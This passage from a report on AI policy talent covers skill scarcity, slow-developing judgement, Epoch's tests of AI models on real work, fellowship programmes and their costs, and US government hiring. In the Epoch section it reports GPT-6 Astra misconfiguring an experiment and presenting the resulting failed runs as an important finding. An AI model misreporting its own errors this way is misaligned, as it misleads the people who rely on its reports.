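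| Correlation between any two abilities | Candidates with all four, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 |
| 0.25 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | about 90 |
| 1 (they always go together) | 1,000 |

Even a modest correlation makes the complete candidate about twenty times as common. The correlation could also be negative, which would make the complete candidate even rarer than one in 10,000. Someone who works in a legislature for ten years can't spend those years training neural networks, and Medvetz's argument that universities prepare people for only one part of a policy expert's job implies something similar.

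Dividing the work among several people changes the result more than any plausible correlation between the abilities. If the abilities are independent, one candidate in a hundred has any given pair. Among 10,000 candidates, about a hundred could handle both the technology and the institutions, and about a hundred could both weigh the policy and draft it. An employer who hires one person from each group gets all four abilities but pays a second salary.

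The drafter and the technical expert still have to understand each other. A drafter who doesn't know that a theft of model weights can't be undone won't think to ask about it, and the technical expert may never see the draft. So each team member probably needs one real strength and a fair grasp of the rest. That standard is much easier to meet. One candidate in 80 is in the top tenth on one particular ability and above average on the other three.

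So many people worked on California's incident rule that none of them had to be good at everything. A new think tank with three employees has fewer ways to divide the work, and I suspect much of the talk about needing impossibly rare people comes from organisations about that size.

### Why judgement develops slowly

Policy judgement is hard to learn because people find out late, if at all, whether a policy was wise. Employers therefore can't take on promising beginners and expect them to have it within a year. That approach more or less works for the technical part of the job, because programmers find out within minutes whether a program runs.

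The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started out on opposite sides of the argument over expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuitions if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained close to 70% of the time.

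People who forecast politics did much worse. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did little better than chance, and simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue" beat them. When events proved them wrong, many said they had nearly been right or had only misjudged the timing, so they learned little from their mistakes. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory.

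Tetlock found that neither a doctorate nor long experience made his experts noticeably more accurate forecasters. An AI policy employer who insists on six years of experience probably gains benefits such as contacts, management skills and knowledge of procedure, but may not get better predictions about which policies will work.

People forecast better when they keep track of their accuracy. In a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team of volunteers who forecast hundreds of world events. About an hour of training in probability made the volunteers roughly 10% more accurate, and the best of them stayed ahead from year to year. The questions had definite answers, usually within months. A policy analyst can practise on similar questions, such as whether a bill will leave committee by June or whether a company will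 drop its opposition after an amendment. Such practice should improve the analyst's sense of what is feasible.

It helps much less in judging whether a policy does good. Suppose that California's first summary of incident reports, due two years after the working group's proposal, lists only three incidents. That could be because the models were safe, because companies ignored incidents, or because the definition of an incident was too narrow. Feedback is also slow. An analyst who works on one proposal at a time and waits three years to see how each turns out will see ten results in a thirty-year career, while a weather forecaster sees ten in less than two weeks.

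### Many applicants, few seniors

The shortage is arguably exaggerated. Young applicants far outnumber the posts, and if an organisation turns away dozens of capable graduates and then complains of a lack of talent, part of the problem may be its unwillingness to train anyone. The same account that described the shortage of senior people also acknowledged that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

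Rapid growth explains much of the mismatch. By rough counts, the number of non-technical AI safety staff grew almost fivefold between 2022 and 2025. If that is roughly right, at most about a fifth of the 2025 staff had been in the field three years earlier. A field growing that fast will be short of experienced people unless it hires them from elsewhere. Former legislative staff, regulators and lawyers already have two or three of the four abilities, and teaching them how AI models work may be quicker than teaching a machine-learning graduate how a budget committee works.

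The shortage of senior people also limits how many new people the field can absorb. A research manager who can check the work of four people can't take on a fifth, even an excellent one, without letting mistakes through. The field can therefore have many good applicants and still face a talent constraint. Fellowships increase the supply of junior people, but they need the same senior people as mentors.

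Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn't Mean There's a Skills Gap* (2021) summarised a study by CSET, the Georgetown centre, that found little evidence of a large, urgent shortage of AI workers. At the time, companies were naming hiring in surveys as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. CSET concluded that any shortage was probably confined to a few highly specialised jobs, such as research scientist. Training routes for software developers and data scientists were catching up with demand, and there was no sign of a gap in less technical jobs such as project management. The economist David Autor told Tech Brew that people always scramble for staff in a hot new field, and contrasted this with surgery or nuclear engineering, where new experts take five to ten years to train.

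The study covered people who build and sell AI, and it came out before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether AI policy lacks people. It is still a good reason to distrust employers' complaints as evidence of a shortage. An employer who says "we can't find anyone" may mean that nobody suitable exists, that nobody suitable will accept the salary, or that the advertisement lists qualifications the job doesn't need. Diana Gehlhaus, who studied the AI workforce at CSET, pointed out that employers may not accept newer credentials such as online certificates, which can exclude qualified people.

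Definitions are also a problem. In a later report, CSET explained that the usual ways of counting the AI workforce mix up people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose jobs AI may change. "AI policy talent" is just as loose a label. It covers both graduates who can summarise a bill, of whom the field has plenty, and former committee directors who can get one amended.

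The technical knowledge that most policy jobs require is closer to the hot new field in Autor's comparison, where supply catches up within a few years. Knowledge of institutions, and the standing that makes officials return a call, are closer to surgery, so I expect them to stay scarce well after the shortage of technical knowledge has eased.

### Can AI systems fill the gap?

AI models can already draft a memo or compare two bills in minutes, so they might do some of the work that organisations can't find people to do. The most relevant evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, because its work resembles that of a think tank. In its *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents. The agents failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

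Epoch expanded the idea in October 2026. Its staff gave six leading models 11 tasks from five areas of their work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project planning. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to each other.

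The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. They also suspect that the models earned their points on the easier items.

One of their examples is a clear case of poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who could run the software but had no sense of what the results ought to look like might make the same mistake, and a busy reader could easily miss it.

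Epoch tested newer models the following month. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if they are meant to check their own drafts.

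The test was small. A single organisation, Epoch, marked a handful of its own tasks, and its staff have an interest in not being replaceable. The test also barred human help, so it measured whether the model could replace analysts. In practice, most analysts would correct the model as they worked. Still, the model's weaknesses match Clarke's list for junior researchers surprisingly well. Epoch responded to the results by both automating and recruiting. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step. The newsletter that announced the October results also advertised openings for researchers and designers.

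Tests in science have produced a similar pattern. R&D World described a study in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The researchers who wrote each of the two papers tested then reviewed the agents' version, and rejected both for faults such as weak experiments and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. These reviewers were judging rivals to their own work, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by the people who ran the study, calls the findings tentative. A much larger study, of 900 agents in 35 laboratories, found their research rigorous but less original than people's and still in need of human guidance, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026).

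Models are improving quickly, and some careful users rate them highly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. His definition leaves out dealing with other people, which takes up much of a lobbyist's or legislative aide's day. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of office work and found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do the whole job. In policy work, deciding what the task is tends to be the hard part.

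For now, AI helps most as a tool for people who already have judgement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, with help from either a newer Claude model or an older one. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This gain of 1.8 times is only the difference between two models, since everyone in the pilot had some AI help. Participants could also check their success by timing the software, and policy analysts have no such simple test of their work. Suppose a senior analyst spends 30 hours drafting a report and 10 checking it. If AI cuts the drafting to 5 hours and the checking grows to 15, the analyst can produce twice as many reports. A beginner who can't tell a good draft from a bad one will also produce more reports, which will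 give senior staff more to read.

The longer-term worry is how junior staff will become senior. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that new employees learn by doing routine tasks, as junior lawyers do by drafting memos for years. Entry-level jobs have already shrunk in some American industries, although SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), from a Washington group that works on technology and national security, notes that people still dispute how much of this is due to AI. A think tank that gives all its bill summaries to a model saves a junior salary now but may have nobody to promote in 2032. It could instead ask junior staff to find the mistakes in the model's drafts and have a senior colleague mark their corrections the same day, which would give them much faster feedback than policy work normally offers. It is still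 unclear whether people learn as much from correcting drafts as from writing them.

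## How are people trained for AI policy work, and does the training help?

Nonprofits provide much of the specialised training for AI policy work, mostly through fellowships in which newcomers work alongside experienced staff. The model dates from 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, sent its first seven scientists and engineers to work in Congress for a year. AAAS later added federal agencies as hosts, and smaller societies sponsor fellows of their own. The American Nuclear Society sends two members each year to work in a congressional office or committee, according to its *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms*. Fellows learn firsthand how bills change in committee, and their host offices get a specialist at little or no cost.

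AI programmes have kept this core, adding introductory courses before it and job-hunting help after it. Few people take every step in order. Clay looked up 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go* and found that only 12% had done another fellowship first.

### From a first course to a permanent job

GovAI runs a free 12-week American course for people who already work in policy. Each week, participants read for three hours and spend two in an evening session where they can question experts, according to GovAI. The course is open to staff in government and at think tanks, so an aide who covers telecoms can learn what model weights are without leaving their job. For people still deciding on a career, the Washington nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation hold a three-day workshop each August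 and pay for travel and lodging. The workshop had 42 participants in 2025, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

There is little solid data on the outcomes of introductory courses. BlueDot Impact, which runs some of the best-known ones, reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain its method.

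The next step is a research fellowship. GovAI offers three-month fellowships in London and Washington, in which each fellow does a project guided by an expert. Applicants for the summer 2026 Washington fellowship completed a written application, an abstract reasoning test, a paid work test, and interviews with reference checks, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). The stipend was $21,000. A cohort has about 20 people, with one research manager for roughly every ten. An estimate from some years ago put the acceptance rate for GovAI's summer fellowship at about 5%. London also has an "applied" track for people who want to work in communications, operations or fundraising, with projects proposed by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists governments, AI companies and RAND among the employers of past fellows, but the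 list doesn't show how many fellows got such jobs.

Placement comes next, and here the Horizon Fellowship is the closest American descendant of the AAAS model. It covers biotechnology and other new technologies as well as AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the timetable for the 2027 cohort:

- **August to November 2026:** applicants answer written questions, take a short paid work test, sit interviews and supply references.
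- **January to March 2027:** those who succeed train part-time and remotely in memo writing and the workings of the federal government, then spend a weekend in Washington.
- **April and May:** fellows approach the offices they want to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews.
- **From about summer:** they start full-time work. Horizon pays them and the host directs what they do.

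Horizon's fellowships have base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 or more for senior fellows. Junior placements last six months and are only at think tanks, while the others last a year and can also be in Congress or the executive branch. Fellows at any level may be able to renew once. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate* advertisement, Horizon placed more than 80 people between 2022 and the start of 2026, when it began training another 35, its largest cohort. Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles.

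TechCongress places people only in Congress. Its founder, Travis Moore, had worked for a House member for six years. He told Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that he founded it because he had been "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up". TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in its latest early-career cohort. According to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, they needed two to six years of experience, served from January to October 2026 and received $6,125 a month. Mid-career fellows get the equivalent of $96,720 a year, according to the same page.

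Of the first 123 fellows, 30 became permanent congressional staff, TechCongress reported when it opened applications for 2026. That is 24%, which looks dismal beside Horizon's 90%, but the two organisations count different things. A TechCongress fellow who leaves for a federal agency or a think tank falls outside the 30, while Horizon would count the same move as a success. Congress also pays badly enough to drive away people who like the work. (Both programmes have critics who object to private donors paying for the people who advise legislators.)

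In Europe, the Talos Network combines several of these steps. Its fellows spend eight weeks in an online reading group and a week in Brussels meeting officials, company staff and researchers. The strongest then get a paid placement of up to six months at a think tank, a government body or an international organisation. Talos, not the host, pays for the placement, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) recalls being one of 20 people chosen from "thousands of applicants" for that spring's cohort, which implies an acceptance rate of 1% or less. Talos now trains about 50 people a year. Of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, 58 moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety, according to the Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*.

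Fellows used to make the last step, from a temporary post to a permanent one, on their own. In April 2025 Horizon started a part-time, remote Career Accelerator that offers mentoring, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. Participants can also get career grants of up to $100,000 each, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). The second cohort had 45 people, and by early 2026 Horizon had approved 15 grants. It was aiming for 100 to 150 participants a year and at least $1 million in grants, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* advertisement. Few participants will get close to $100,000, since $1 million spread evenly would come to about $7,000 to $10,000 each.

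### The cost of one person who stays

Talos publishes enough to allow a rough calculation. It planned to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year. If they stay in the field at the same rate as earlier alumni, the cost works out as follows:

€2,500,000 ÷ 50 = €50,000 per fellow

€50,000 ÷ (58/83) ≈ €71,500 per person who stays

This figure is probably a little high, because the budget also pays for an alumni network and a new programme for senior people. Talos quotes donors much lower prices, at €1,000 for a place at the Brussels summit and €20,000 for a six-month junior placement. Together these come to about €30,000 per person who stays, but they leave out the cost of the staff who recruit, teach and match the fellows.

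American fellowships cost more, mainly because they pay a Washington salary for longer. A mid-level Horizon fellow receives $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. With 90% of alumni staying in policy, that is about $167,000 per person retained, excluding Horizon's own staff costs. A ten-month TechCongress stipend is $61,250. If a quarter of fellows become permanent congressional staff, the stipends cost around $250,000 per permanent staffer. Coefficient Giving's average grant for training and similar "capacity-building" work is about $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). That is enough to employ two Horizon fellows for a year.

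Most of the American money pays for work as well as training, though. A fellow who spends a year drafting hearing questions has helped the committee even if she then returns to industry. A fair estimate of what the training cost would subtract the value of that year's work, which could be most of the total. This argument is harder to make for reading groups.

### Would they have got there anyway?

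None of these retention figures shows that the training worked. A programme that picks 20 people out of thousands will choose those who are clever, determined and already interested in the subject. Many of them would have found a job in AI policy without help, so retention could be high even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

The cost of an additional person therefore depends on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. The table uses Talos's budget and rounds its retention rate to 70%, or 35 of every 50 fellows.

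| Fellows who would have entered anyway | People added, per 50 fellows | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | about €71,000 |
| 30% | 20 | €125,000 |
| 50% | 10 | €250,000 |
| 60% | 5 | €500,000 |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate for Talos or any similar programme. The bottom row isn't absurd for a fellowship that accepts 1% of applicants.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, adds a second condition, which is that a placement adds a person to the field only if there is also a talent constraint for that kind of post. Suppose a fellow would have stayed in banking without the programme and now gets a job at a think tank. If the think tank would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, the field has gained very little. Almost nobody has checked whether this happens, since that means asking employers about their second choice. Thomas-Walters found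 one organisation that comes close to doing so, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

Programmes usually assess their effect by surveying alumni. MATS, a large fellowship that mainly trains technical AI safety researchers but also has a policy track, is the most open about its results. In a survey from about two years ago, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But that figure combines "possibly" with the stronger answer "probably", and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way in. Fewer than half of the alumni responded. MATS ran another survey in 2025, which drew mostly engaged and successful alumni. In an analysis of its own selection data,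 MATS (2026) advises treating those answers only as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

Among alumni who answered the 2025 survey, 32 said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 cited a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor, according to MATS. Better skills benefit the whole field. A stronger CV makes it somewhat easier for employers to tell applicants apart, but it mostly helps its owner beat other candidates. Contacts and credentials probably account for even more of the benefit of policy fellowships, because employers in Washington and Brussels hire so much through personal networks.

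Outside reviews are not much more conclusive. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a report for donors written when Horizon had placed about 50 fellows, was based on interviews with several fellows and other people in Washington. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge recommended the organisation but judged it too early to be confident about its effect on careers. Employers also seem to like Talos's alumni. Talos reports that it ranked second among sources of AI policy talent in a 2025 survey of hiring needs by 80,000 Hours, though that ranking could reflect good selection as easily as good teaching.

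Clay's data have the advantage of coming from outside the programmes. Around 80% of the alumni in the sample were still working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional, since it comes from a quick classification done partly with AI tools. The sample includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. If the sample covers half of alumni and only 40% of the other half stayed, the true figure is 60%. Another 11% went on to a further fellowship (19% among Talos alumni). A further fellowship may be a sensible second internship, or it may be a sign that permanent jobs are hard to get.

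### The missing comparison

Programmes can get better evidence fairly easily by comparing applicants who just made the admissions cutoff with those who just missed it. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Applicants who scored 81 are almost the same as those who scored 79, apart from luck on the day. If 70% of the first group work in AI policy eighteen months later, compared with 55% of the second, the programme probably caused most of the difference. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't require rejecting anyone who would otherwise have been admitted, and evaluators can find most of the outcomes in public career profiles.

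Researchers in other fields have often compared people just above and just below a selection cutoff. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares applicants whom Texas's 35 public universities barely admitted with those they barely rejected. The typical applicant just above the cutoff became 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Dutch research grants, which are closer to fellowships. Young scientists who narrowly won an early grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed it. These results show that an early award can change a career even when the recipient is no better than the applicants who just missed it.

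Selection for AI fellowships looks noisy enough to estimate the effect of training by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made around 120 offers. When it checked three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test strongly predicted who got in but had no relation to how well they did. An applicant just below the cutoff could easily have been as good as one just above it.

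Yet nobody in the field seems to have published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including Horizon, Talos, BlueDot and MATS, and found that none had released results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit did not cover GovAI or TechCongress. ML4Good, which runs training camps, later published its own impact assessment and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

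Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle. A study needs about 90 people on each side of the admissions cutoff to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 70% and 50%, and about 350 on each side to detect one between 70% and 60%. A full discontinuity design needs more. A programme with ten people just above the cutoff in each round, and two rounds a year, would take more than four years to reach 90. Five such programmes could together reach 90 in a year if they agreed on what counts as success and had a lawful basis for using old applications.

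Ryan Kidd of MATS defended the programmes in the discussion that followed. He argued that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner, so whether they would have entered it eventually is the wrong test. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail, though it hasn't published those investigations. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want the best applicants, and because AI may match human abilities within a few years.

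The point about speed is reasonable, but comparing how long fellows and near-miss applicants took to find a first job would be a good way to test it. The objection to lotteries doesn't apply to a study of past applicants. The private investigations may be excellent, but other funders and prospective fellows can't learn from them.

A staff member at ML4Good objected that in a cohort of 15, the best three participants may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff would not capture the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. Either could be right, and the study would not settle the question. But a funder could use it to decide whether to pay for 60 places or 50, which is the kind of decision funders face most often.

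### More fellows than supervisors

Even a programme that works well may be training people for the wrong kind of work. Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), expects between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows to finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, although many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Most of this work is technical. By another count, only about seven fellowships train people for jobs outside research, such as running projects or making grants, and they have about 300 fellows this year.

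In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who also reported a shortage of senior staff to supervise juniors. Employers respond by becoming extremely selective, so promising people who have finished a fellowship still can't get hired. The interviewees expected AI to make this worse by raising the standard a junior has to meet. Few of them worked on policy, but policy employers face much the same limit on how many juniors each senior person can supervise.

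A fellowship programme can grow much faster than the organisations that hire from it, because fellows leave after three months while employees stay longer. One GovAI research manager who supervises ten fellows in each of two yearly cohorts trains 20 people a year. Suppose that a think tank manager can supervise four juniors and that each stays for two years. That manager has two openings a year, so employing all 20 fellows would take ten such managers. Some fellows go to companies or ministries that have their own supervisors, which eases the shortage of openings but doesn't eliminate it.

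Defenders of the programmes reply that today's fellows are future supervisors and founders. GovAI points to alumni who started the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international talks on AI safety, and Trajectory Labs, which builds tests for AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn has said that his organisation, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. These are the programmes' favourite examples, but one founder who creates ten jobs makes up for many fellows who leave the field. Henry Manne's law and economics fellowships are also an encouraging precedent, since about half of the fellows became academics who could train others.

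If every manager's team produces one new manager every four years, the number of managers doubles in that time, growing by about 19% a year. By rough counts of non-technical AI safety staff, the field grew by about 70% a year between 2022 and 2025. At those rates, the shortage of supervisors will worsen for as long as the field's rapid growth lasts, even though the fellowships are doing what their defenders say.

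Several programmes have started to recruit people who can supervise straight away. Horizon added a senior level for its 2027 cohort, open to people with 12 or more years of experience, and it runs a separate fellowship that sends experienced professionals into the executive branch as quickly as possible. Talos launched a Policy Leaders Programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years of experience. It prices a 12-month senior placement at €50,000, or about €4,200 a month, compared with €3,300 a month for a junior one. The extra €900 is well worth paying if the senior person can manage even two juniors. Talos says it doesn't yet know whether experienced recruits will have more impact. Someone who has run a team in a ministry or a bank for a decade may also not want to start again as a fellow.

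## Why do governments struggle to hire and keep AI policy staff?

A government that wants an AI specialist has to find one who meets its nationality rules, fit the salary into a published scale and often wait for a security check. Private employers skip most of this. The rules are meant to stop politicians from handing jobs to their friends, but they suit careers that last decades. In AI, the best candidates have other offers and their knowledge can be out of date within a year.

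### How public hiring works

Most white-collar US federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay table with 15 grades. The duties of the job determine the grade, so an agency competing with a rival offer can usually raise a candidate's pay by only a few steps within that grade. Nobody on the schedule can earn more than $197,200 in 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses broader pay bands, but their upper limit is about the same.

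Filling a federal job takes about 100 days on average, against an official target of 80. A human resources officer, who may know nothing about machine learning, advertises the post, decides who is qualified, applies the legal preference for veterans, and sends the manager a shortlist. For years many agencies relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, which favours people who give themselves top marks for everything. The Chance to Compete Act of December 2024 pushes agencies towards practical tests and lets specialists help judge them.

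Security clearances add further delay. An analyst who studies how foreign spies might steal model weights needs to read classified reports, and in early 2025 the average top-secret clearance took around eight months. These delays can hold up a whole agency. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It was trying to replace staff lost in the previous year's cuts.

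Long waits drive away the strongest candidates first. Suppose a post takes eleven months to fill, including clearance, and an average candidate has a 5% chance each month of accepting another job. This candidate has about a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) of still being available at the end, while a sought-after candidate with a 15% monthly chance of leaving has about a 17% chance (0.85¹¹). Cutting the wait to three months would raise those figures to 86% and 61%. The percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same pattern.

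Citizenship rules shrink the pool of candidates. With few exceptions, regular US civil service posts are open only to citizens and nationals, while more than half of new American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas. The European Commission normally requires citizenship of an EU member state, so Brexit has left its AI Office largely unable to recruit British researchers, even though Britain is Europe's main centre for AI safety work. Britain is less strict and opens most civil service posts to Irish and Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work there.

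American agencies have several ways around the normal process:

- **Direct hire** lets an agency skip the ranking of applicants and the veterans' preference where it can show a shortage.
- **The Intergovernmental Personnel Act** of 1970 lets a university, state government or qualifying nonprofit lend someone to an agency for up to two years, renewable once. The lender can go on paying the salary, and some placement fellowships depend on this.
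- **Special government employees** can advise for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job.
- **Critical pay** allows a salary of around $250,000 for a few posts, but the agency needs approval from both the personnel office and the budget office.

These routes help governments hire people but do less to retain them, because two of the routes are temporary by design. A manager who has never used one may also need months to get the paperwork right.

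### What the same person could earn elsewhere

An AI policy analyst in Washington with about eight years of experience might join a federal agency at grade 14. The think tank figure is the base salary of a mid-level Horizon fellow, who may work at a think tank. Actual think tank salaries vary widely around that figure. The company range is approximate and is based on recent job advertisements for experienced policy staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

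| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| Federal agency, grade 14 | $144,000 to $187,000 |
| Think tank | about $130,000 |
| Leading AI company | roughly $200,000 to $300,000, plus shares |

Government pay compares well with think tank pay, and federal pensions add to its advantage, so when an agency loses a policy analyst to a think tank, pay is probably not the reason. But an analyst would earn about $170,000 more over two years at the middle of the companies' salary range than at the middle of grade 14, not counting shares, which could be worth more than the salary.

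The pay gap is much wider for the engineers and scientists who test models. Universities lost AI researchers to industry first, and their experience is good evidence of how such a gap can drain a sector of staff. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the average American computer science professor's pay at $113,000 and that of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. In 2011 new AI PhDs were as likely to enter academia as industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to industry. Klyman and colleagues blame a lack of computing power as well as lower pay, because a researcher with eight chips can't run the experiments that a company runs with thousands. A government testing team without its own computing budget has the same problem, which higher pay wouldn't fix.

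### Four public bodies

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that governments now have AI safety institutes but "they've had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He gave no figures, and he had a reason to stress the difficulty because he was explaining why philanthropists should fund such expertise outside government. The history of four public bodies supports his claim for the United States, but less clearly for other countries.

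Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and chose its director for a six-year term. The office kept a small permanent staff and drew on many outside advisers and contractors, so it could consult a leading chemist without permanently matching a chemical company's salary. John Gibbons directed it for more than 13 years, until he left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser. The office produced about 750 studies.

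In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. The office then had 143 full-time staff and an annual budget of $21.9 million. It had recruited capable people on public salaries for two decades, but that did not protect it. Its studies often took more than a year, too slow for many votes, and few members were willing to defend it. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, did not set up a full technology assessment team until 2019, long after most of the old staff had moved on.

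The federal drive to hire AI experts lasted barely a year. President Biden called for a "talent surge" in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and two months later the personnel office approved direct hire for several kinds of AI job. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. Many of them worked on how agencies could use AI, so the gain for AI policy was smaller than the total. Still, the drive showed that the government could recruit quickly once senior officials cared about it.

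President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and froze most civilian hiring. His administration then dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a post and have little legal protection. NIST lost 73 of them. Cutting staff this way falls hardest on the newest recruits, who in 2025 included many of the people hired in the surge. By December the administration was recruiting again. It announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, with expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Candidates who had seen the earlier recruits lose their jobs had good reason to hesitate about applying.

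CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025 and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has spent much of 2026 without a settled leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters, which cited The Information (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

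By November other staff had also left, and CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the end of publication is a serious loss for recruitment. Many researchers accept lower pay in government because their peers will read their work. Without publication, the main thing left to offer them is influence over decisions they can't discuss.

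CAISI also can't afford many people. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while a June document from a congressional office lists its appropriation as $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving made a single $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Grants of that size often cover several years, but Redwood can plan on its funding more reliably than CAISI can.

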